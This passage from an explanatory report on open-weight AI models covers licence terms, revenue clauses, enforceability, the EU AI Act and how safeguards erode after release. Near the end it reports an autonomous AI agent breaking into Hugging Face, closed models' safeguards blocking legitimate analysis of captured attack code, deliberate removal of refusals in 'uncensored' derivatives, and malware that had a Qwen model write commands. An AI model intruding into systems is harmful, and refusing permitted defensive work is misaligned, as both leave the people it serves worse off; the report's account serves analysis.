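The policy for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model from 2026, is much shorter. MiniMax forbids illegal content, harm to minors, disinformation meant to cause harm, the promotion of hatred or discrimination, and support for "any military purpose". The military ban has no exception for defensive or medical work, so an army hospital would risk breaching it by using the model to schedule appointments.

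A use policy is a weak safeguard against deliberate misuse. A person planning a cyber attack already faces prison, and losing a licence adds little to that. Policies have more effect on established companies, whose lawyers read them and whose customers may ask about them. They may therefore discourage a cautious hospital from using BLOOM to summarise patients' records. This is a reason to keep lists of banned uses short and specific, and not to count a policy as a safety measure when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

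### Charging large companies

Since 2025 several developers have added licence conditions based on revenue. For Kimi K2, for example, Moonshot added one paragraph to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026). The Kimi K3 licence keeps that rule, with the name changed to "Kimi K3", and adds a much stricter one.

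The stricter rule covers "Model as a Service", Moonshot AI's term for giving other people access to a model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially if it or any of its affiliates runs such a business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

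The definition excludes products in which the model powers only particular features, such as a button that summarises a document, and services that only relay requests to a model that someone else hosts. Companies of any size may use Kimi K3 internally, and they can access it through Moonshot's products or its certified partners without an agreement.

The $20 million threshold covers the whole group's revenue from all sources, not just its revenue from Kimi. The blog Interconnected calls it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Read literally, the clause also applies to more than hosting Kimi. A cloud company that rents out only Qwen models would still need an agreement before putting Kimi K3 into a translation app, because it runs a Model as a Service business.

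MiniMax's licence allows free use for non-commercial purposes. A company that uses the model commercially has to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax a one-time notice by email. If the products that use the model bring in more than $20 million a year, the company needs written authorisation instead. Unlike Moonshot, MiniMax counts only revenue from those products. But it defines commercial use broadly, to include using the model through an interface to support a company's operations, so some internal uses that Moonshot exempts may require notice to MiniMax.

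Zhipu set a far higher threshold for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, explains that the licence follows MIT almost word for word, with one extra condition. A Model as a Service business whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over 12 months has to pass a security review before any commercial use, and Zhipu decides what the review covers. The condition's purpose is unclear, because the companies it affects are among the best equipped to secure a model and monitor its users, while a small host with neither ability can offer GLM-5.3 without any review. The clause may give Zhipu some leverage over the largest cloud companies.

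Meta describes the Muse Model License for Muse Spark Open as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, the licence requires "Built with Muse" on products, compliance with an acceptable use policy, and a separate licence for companies above a revenue threshold. These terms also apply to the model's outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether a company can safely use Muse to write training data. The licence allows internal research and internal applications.

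Lambert's article gives the Muse threshold as $20 million a month across the whole business. His lecture five days later groups Muse with Kimi K3 as "$20M, for inference services" and gives no period. If the lecture meant $20 million a year, its threshold would be a twelfth of the article's, which comes to $240 million a year. The article's figure is more specific, but a company with annual revenue between $20 million and $240 million should check the licence itself.

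None of these licences sets a price. Lambert says that developers use the thresholds to negotiate a share of what other companies earn from hosting their models. This helps developers because a cloud company can download a model that was expensive to train and undercut the developer's own service. But the cloud company can't work out its costs until it has talked to the developer, its competitor.

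Moonshot and Zhipu added licence conditions in 2026, but Google removed them from Gemma, and MiniMax relaxed its terms. MiniMax's earlier M2.7 model required written permission for all commercial use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 5 million monthly users and $30 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates. It wants to host a model, fine-tune it for legal research and sell access to other businesses, which will write their own prompts. Doing so would make it a Model as a Service business.

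| Licence | Threshold for a separate agreement or review | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek, GLM-5.2) | None | Keep the notices in any copies it passes on |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | None | The same, and mark any changed files it passes on |
| Llama 2 | 700 million monthly users | Follow the use policy; don't train other language models on the outputs |
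| Llama 4 | 700 million monthly users | Follow the use policy; display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" first in the model's name; choose another model if based in the EU |
| BLOOM | None | Put the use restrictions into its customers' contracts |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | None | The same, using Google's restrictions |
| Kimi K3 | $20 million in group revenue over 12 months, for model hosts | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before starting |
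| MiniMax M3 | $20 million a year from products using the model | Display "Built with MiniMax M3"; send a notice, or get authorisation if above the threshold |
| GLM-5.3 | $10 billion in group revenue over 12 months, for model hosts | Keep the notices in any copies it passes on |
| Muse Spark Open | $20 million a month across the business, according to Lambert | Follow the use policy; display "Built with Muse" |

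The permissive licences require even less than the table suggests. Their conditions apply to copies of the work, and a customer who sends prompts to a server doesn't receive a copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines may therefore have no conditions to meet. BLOOM's and Gemma's terms differ because they count hosted access as distribution.

Kimi K3 is the only model here for which the company would clearly need an agreement. Fine-tuning it first wouldn't help, because the clause also covers derivative works. The company could avoid needing an agreement by instead selling a finished legal research tool that used Kimi only for fixed features, as long as neither it nor an affiliate hosted models for others. It wouldn't have to display Kimi's name either, since 5 million users and $2.5 million a month are far below both limits.

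Under the MiniMax M3 licence, whether the company needs authorisation depends on where its $30 million comes from. If the new service earns $8 million and the rest comes from older products that don't use the model, a notice is enough. If the company moves those products to M3, its revenue from products using the model passes $20 million and it needs authorisation. For Muse Spark Open, the company's revenue of $2.5 million a month is well below the threshold in Lambert's article, but it would be over the limit if the threshold were actually $20 million a year.

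### Does copyright protect weights?

These answers depend on the licences being enforceable. Lambert notes that most of their terms haven't been tested in court, and there is a more basic doubt about what right the developer is licensing.

Most software licences rest on copyright. Copying a program without permission is normally illegal, so the owner can grant permission on conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignored the conditions of an open-source licence for model railway software could be infringing copyright as well as breaching a contract.

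Copyright protects original human expression, and it is unclear whether weights contain any. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training settings, but an automatic process sets the value of each weight, and nobody could say what a particular weight expresses. US courts have refused copyright to a picture that an AI system made without a human author. That case wasn't about weights, but the same reasoning could count against them. A developer could argue, however, that selecting the data and designing the training gives the weights enough human authorship, much as an editor can have rights in an anthology. This argument seems weaker the more the selection was automated.

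Other rights protect published weights poorly. EU law protects databases that required a large investment, but it was written for collections of separate items that people can look up, which weights are not. Trade secret law protects private weights, but publishing them ends that protection. Copyright does cover the code and documentation that come with a model, though other people can write replacements.

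The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, from 2025, tries to avoid the problem of which rights apply to a model. The text, published by SPDX as *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0*, covers the model's architecture and parameters, along with related data, documentation and software. It grants permission under whichever rights exist, including copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. This works for a permissive licence because a user with permission under every possible right doesn't need to know which one applies. It can't help a developer that wants to stop somebody's use of a model, because the developer must identify a right that the person has violated.

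### Whether the terms bind later recipients

Even if weights have no copyright, a licence can still be a contract. Contracts bind only those who agree to them, so whether the licence binds someone can depend on how they got the files.

Meta has the strongest case against someone who downloaded Llama 2 from its Hugging Face page, because that page asks visitors to share their contact information and accept the terms first. Suppose that person reposts the files elsewhere without the agreement, and a stranger downloads them. The first person has broken the contract by leaving out the agreement, but the stranger never accepted it. If copyright protects the files, Meta could act against the stranger directly, because copying them would require permission wherever they came from. If it doesn't, Meta could probably act only against the first person.

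BLOOM's and Gemma's terms require each distributor to bind the next recipient to them. This chain of contracts breaks at the first person who doesn't pass on the terms. Large hosting sites help to preserve it by showing a licence label with each model. For example, Unsloth's compressed copy of Muse Spark Open still carries the Muse licence label. A label at least makes it harder for a company to argue that it didn't know about the terms.

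Licence conditions on the use of outputs are even harder to enforce. If a Llama 2 user publishes a collection of the model's answers, someone else can train on them without having seen Meta's licence. The answers probably have no copyright of their own if no person shaped them.

The wording of Kimi K2's licence is also unclear. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked what it means for the model to be "used for" a product. For example, does a company have to display Kimi's name if it uses Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trains its own model on the result? Duan also asked what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the licence permits sublicensing. Kimi K3's licence defines Model as a Service carefully but still doesn't resolve these questions.

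### Who could sue

Normally only the developer can enforce its licence. Someone defrauded with the help of Llama can't sue for a breach of Meta's use policy, because the policy is part of an agreement between Meta and the user, so they have to rely on ordinary law. Anyone who fine-tunes the model and adds their own terms can enforce those terms.

To enforce a licence, the developer also has to find the breach, identify who committed it and choose a court. Meta's Llama licences specify Californian law and courts. The licences for Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 don't specify either, so a dispute between Moonshot and a German hosting company could begin with an argument about which country's law applies.

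Payment clauses are easier to enforce than use policies. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 without an agreement is easy to find because it advertises the service, and Moonshot can estimate its loss from what other hosts pay. If an anonymous user writes scam emails with Llama, Meta may never find out, and even if it did, it would struggle to show that the breach had cost it money. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only the most flagrant violations of the Muse licence.

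A weak licence can still influence careful companies. A bank or a company preparing for a takeover has to list its legal risks, and an uncertain clause may lead it to choose an Apache 2.0 model instead. Lambert doubts that licences have so far decided which models people adopt, but he regards complicated custom terms as an unnecessary risk for developers trying to win users back.

### The EU's open-source exemption

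In the European Union, the choice of licence also affects the developer's legal duties. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

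Article 53 of the Act exempts providers of open-source models from both documentation duties, and Article 54 exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

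Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't meet that condition if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A licence may require credit to the developer. It may also include narrow restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

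MIT and Apache 2.0 meet this test. Llama's licences fail it because of the threshold of 700 million users, even if it affects few companies. Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Muse Spark Open fail because some businesses need a separate agreement. GLM-5.3 very likely fails too, since the largest hosts need Zhipu's approval, even though the licence works like MIT for almost everyone else. BLOOM is harder to classify because its ban on predicting crimes could count as protecting fundamental rights, but its rule about labelling all generated text is broader than that.

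The provider also must not charge for the model. The Commission considers more than the download price, so a model could lose the exemption if users had to buy support or hand over personal data to get it. The provider may sell optional services alongside a free model.

### Models with systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers. A common estimate of the computing used in pretraining is

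$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1's largest model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. It could do so sooner in practice, because the Commission also counts computing for later training and for generating synthetic data. The larger gpt-oss model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token and would need more than 300 trillion tokens, so it is probably below the threshold.

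A provider above the threshold has to notify the Commission, test the model (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to show that its model doesn't carry systemic risk despite the computing used. These duties apply even if the model has an Apache 2.0 licence. The exemption therefore helps developers of small and medium-sized models most, and developers of the most powerful models gain little under EU law by giving up their custom terms.

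Two of these duties don't suit open weights well. A provider can't watch for incidents on private machines, and protecting weights against theft does little good once anyone can download them.

The company in the example wouldn't normally take on the developer's duties by fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be over 10²⁵ operations, far beyond the budget of a company with $30 million in revenue.

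Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. It didn't propose changing the open-source exemption for models.

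## What happens to models after release

After a developer uploads a model, other people copy it, compress it, train it further, host it and build it into applications, mostly without dealing with the developer. The model's refusals, the filter model and the licence can each get lost at a different step.

| Step | Refusals in the weights | Filter model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Unchanged | A separate download, easily left behind | The copier may leave out the terms |
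| Compressed version | Probably similar, but not identical | As above | The uploader chooses the label |
| Derivative model | Often weaker, sometimes removed on purpose | As above | The uploader often chooses a looser label |
| Hosted service | The same as in the version hosted | The host decides | The host may need an agreement with the developer |
| Application | The same, though instructions from the application can change behaviour | The application's developer or the host decides | Users may not know which model they are using |

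### Compressed versions

Many people can't run a large model in its original form, so they use a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest method, a program chooses a step size s and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of s:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

If each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and no weight changes by more than 0.05. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a 30-billion-parameter model such as Muse Glimmer takes up about 15 gigabytes instead of 60.

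Rounding doesn't target refusals, so a compressed model will probably still refuse requests that the original firmly refused. But rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, so it may now answer a request that the original only just refused. A developer's published violation rate is therefore only an approximate guide to the compressed version, and it becomes less accurate with heavier compression.

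Developers make few of these versions themselves. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models, including image models, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many users are therefore running a file that the original developer neither made nor tested.

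### Derivative models

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in the summer of 2026, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, according to Constellation Research. The total had passed 170,000 by the autumn report, according to 凤凰网. These totals combine very different kinds of work. If Hugging Face counts every GGUF conversion as a derivative, then conversions, which involve no new training, make up nearly a fifth of the summer figure.

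Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it, and some uploaders remove them deliberately and advertise the result as "uncensored". A derivative that keeps its refusals also keeps the original developer's judgement about what to refuse. The AI Wire notes that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the summer report build on Chinese ones. An American label therefore doesn't mean that an American company wrote the model's safety policy.

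Licence labels tend to become less restrictive from parent models to their derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared these labels on Hugging Face. When a Gemma derivative had a different label from its parent, the new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither licence contains the use restrictions that Google's older Gemma terms require people to pass on. A wrong label doesn't prove a breach, because the uploader may have included Google's agreement among the files, but it would mislead anyone who reads only the label.

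### A legal model built on Kimi K3

In 2026, Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, launched Tenet, a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that Harvey trained further, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. For years, Harvey had sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Harvey reports that Tenet ranked first on the contracts part of its Legal Agent Benchmark and second overall. Tenet also did substantially better than Kimi K3 on two other companies' legal tests, which Harvey hadn't used in training. The gains came largely from more detailed answers and better citations, and Harvey had seen similar gains when it trained other models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, says that Tenet cost $5.92 per task, compared with $5.62 for Kimi K3, and completed nearly twice as many tasks.

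Fireworks AI also checked whether the training had damaged other abilities by comparing Tenet with Kimi K3 on four benchmarks of legal knowledge and reasoning, and found little loss. That check is sensible for a legal product, but it doesn't measure refusals, which can become less frequent while other scores hold up fairly well, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

A law firm choosing such a model would want at least two more comparisons with the original. The first would cover rates of violations and false refusals, because criminal lawyers often ask about crimes and need answers. The second would cover resistance to planted instructions, because the model reads documents written by the opposing side. Both tests already exist, and running them would cost little compared with training a model of this size.

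The hosting clause in Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't cover a finished legal product like Harvey's, but it may cover Fireworks AI, which rents out models. A company in Harvey's position can therefore depend on its supplier's agreement with Moonshot without signing one itself.

### Hosting firms and applications

A hosting company runs the weights on its own servers and sells access to them. It can keep logs, install a filter and close accounts, so it has some of the control that the developer gave up. But each host sets its own rules, and a customer blocked by one can move to another or download the weights. Safety test results for a model on one host may not apply to the same model elsewhere.

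Last, the application's developer writes the system message, decides which tools the model can use and may add another filter. Users often don't know which model an application uses. The Composer model in the programming tool Cursor, for example, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. A user who reads about a fault in an open model may not know that their own software uses that model.

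### How many people use open models

Mozilla's 2026 survey, conducted with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so the 79% includes many people who experiment with open models but don't offer them to customers. Developers most often complained about computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%).

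Traffic figures show faster growth. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many providers, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had received the most requests of any company for the previous 51 weeks. On a similar service run by Vercel, the share of tokens going to open models rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, Gillin reports.

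These services are a poor sample of all AI use. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it because the service has a limited range of models and users and attracts people looking for models that aren't easily available elsewhere. A large company that uses only GPT-6 will probably buy it directly from OpenAI and so not appear in the figures. People who run Qwen on their own computers don't appear either.

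Counting tokens also makes cheap models look more important than counting money does. In the autumn report, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 cost $50. A company that bought 8 million output tokens from GLM and 2 million from Claude would get 80% of its tokens from the open model but spend only 26% of its money on it, or $35 out of $135.

Download counts, by contrast, include local use but don't show what anyone did with the files. Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen in 2026 up to its summer report, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Fortune (2026) reports 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen comes first on either Hugging Face's count or Alibaba's, though Alibaba claimed higher figures, with over 3 billion downloads (about 50% more) and 300,000 derivatives (about twice as many).

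Much of this activity is automatic. One popular program for running models downloads a small Meta model from 2022 every time its developers test a change. The AI Wire notes that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1%. Download totals are therefore a very poor measure of how much models like Kimi K3 are used, because one company may download such a model once and then run it for thousands of customers.

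Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to try to correct for this. They counted one download per user per day, left out models with fewer than 200 downloads and, in many comparisons, counted only downloads of models less than a year old. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Another 23.8% went to international and online groups, many of which repackage models from both countries, so the shares depend heavily on whether a copy is credited to the group that repackaged it or to the original developer. For example, a download of a volunteer group's compressed Qwen could be credited to the group or to Alibaba, depending on the method.

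The evidence on research use is clearer. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed models by three to one, according to the autumn report.

### Do permissive licences attract developers?

Qwen has the most derivatives and mostly uses Apache 2.0. According to The AI Wire's summary, Hugging Face's summer report attributes Qwen's lead to its licence, regular releases and wide range of sizes. These three causes occurred together, so we can't tell from the total number of derivatives how much each contributed.

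Comparing Qwen with other permissively licensed models suggests that size affects downloads more than licence terms do. In December 2025, five small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had more downloads than all the models Interconnects was tracking from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same licence as Qwen, and Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 under the even simpler MIT licence, so their terms can't explain why they were so far behind. A student can fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, but Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax publish almost nothing below 70 billion.

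Restrictive licence terms haven't stopped people from using strong models either. Llama had roughly 32,000 derivatives in the summer count, despite its custom licence. Harvey chose Kimi K3 even though it has one of the stricter revenue clauses, presumably because the model did well on long legal tasks.

Price partly explains why people choose open models over closed ones. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 scored one point below Claude Fable 5 but cost an average of $3.99 per task, against $13.41. Price explains less well why people choose one open family over another, since competing hosts can offer any permissively licensed model at close to the cost of running it. A licence that charges hosts may change this by raising the model's price.

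DeepSeek's small versions of R1 would allow a fairer test of the licence's effect. DeepSeek trained some from Llama and others from Qwen, using the same examples, and released them together. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter Llama version with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version would control for developer, release date and, roughly, size, but not for differences in the quality of the starting models.

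Download counts may understate how much licences affect commercial use, because they include many downloads by hobbyists, who can ignore a clause that a cloud platform's lawyers have to take seriously.

### How restrictions disappear on the way to applications

Some use restrictions are hard to find from the start. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Qwen's model cards, the pages that describe each model, don't mention it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 models and found that 61.4% use permissive licences and 17.8% use custom licences with an acceptable use policy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 12.1% of all models on Hugging Face have a licence that restricts users' behaviour.

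In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models to finished software. They collected the labels of 1.6 million models and selected 9,112 that had more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that contained the models' names. A name in a comment doesn't prove that a program uses the model, so they analysed the structure of each file and looked for about 11,000 code patterns that load or run a model. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 of the models. Finally, they used a licence scanner to identify every licence in each project and checked whether each was compatible with the model's licence.

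Of 362,424 links between a model's licence and a project's, 35.5% were conflicts. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a project with the same kind of licence. When the model's licence was permissive, the project's was also permissive 92% of the time.

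The 35.5% figure depends on a debatable reading of the law. A typical project contains a line of code that downloads Llama from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The project contains no weights, and its MIT licence covers only the code its author wrote. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that the project must still include the model's terms, because machine learning licences commonly require downstream applications to do so. A lawyer could argue that the project doesn't distribute Llama at all, and that each user gets it from Meta's page and accepts the terms there.

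Leaving out the conflicts between machine learning licences and permissive ones reduces the rate to 5.3%. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue, correctly, that the older rules miss restrictions specific to AI, but the wide range shows that much of the result depends on the choice of rules. The study also covers only public Python projects, not the private software of companies, which have more reason to check licences.

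Even on the narrower reading, the loss of information matters because someone who sees "MIT" on a project will reasonably assume they can use it for anything, unaware that the model inside has a list of forbidden uses. Most of the conflicts are also easy to fix. The team's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of those between models and applications.

### Enforcement in practice

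Meta's best-known licence dispute was over a military adaptation of Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. They intended the resulting tool, ChatBIT, for gathering and processing intelligence. The researchers didn't say in their paper whether the military was using it.

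Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy. It could do little else, since the researchers already had the weights and a Californian court has no practical power over a Chinese military academy. A few days later Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, despite the policy's general ban on military uses.

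The ban didn't stop the Chinese researchers, but American defence companies evidently took it seriously enough for Meta's permission to matter, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about hostile armies would want.

Hosting platforms can act faster than courts. After the first LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the program down. This didn't require a ruling on whether copyright protects weights, because platforms usually remove material when they receive a notice, before any dispute is resolved. The notice had no effect on copies already circulating on file-sharing networks.

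A host can also remove a model that breaks no licence. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan and used it to run bots there. GPT-J's Apache licence allowed this, but Hugging Face judged the model harmful and disabled downloads. Such decisions give the site considerable power over which models people can easily find. In September 2026 Nvidia, which publishes open models that compete with others on the site, bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion.

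Public embarrassment can get a copied model withdrawn when the original developer doesn't want to sue. In 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, which closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from a Chinese company and Tsinghua University. The Chinese team had trained its model on unpublished scans of ancient bamboo slips, and Llama3-V could read the same characters and made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model. Few models contain a hidden mark like this, so most unacknowledged copying is probably harder to prove.

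### What is known about misuse

Tests of what open models can do, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, don't show how often criminals use the models. The evidence on that is mainly individual cases.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The program sent instructions to one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models through a service on Hugging Face, then ran the commands the model returned, which collected documents and information about the computer. This is good evidence of real misuse, but the commands were simple enough for the attackers to have written themselves, so the model may have added little. The attackers also relied on a hosted copy of the model, and the host could cut off their access.

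Other reported criminal uses are less clear. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails, reportedly ran on GPT-J. By 2025 other sellers were using the name for products built on different models. The security company Cato Networks traced one to Mistral's open Mixtral and another to xAI's closed Grok, so a count of "WormGPT attacks" would mix open and closed models.

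A fraudulent email normally contains no trace of the model that wrote it. Developers of closed models can search their logs for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody has logs for private copies of an open model. Published cases will therefore overstate closed models' share of misuse. For example, if investigators detected 20% of the misuse of closed models and 1% of the misuse of open ones, 100 known closed cases and 10 known open ones would imply true totals of about 500 and 1,000. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the recorded cases can't show which kind of model criminals use more.

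Even a complete count wouldn't measure the harm caused by open weights, because some attackers would otherwise have used a closed model or written the material themselves. It would also leave out the attacks that open models help to stop. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, The AI Wire reports. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2 to work with attack code.
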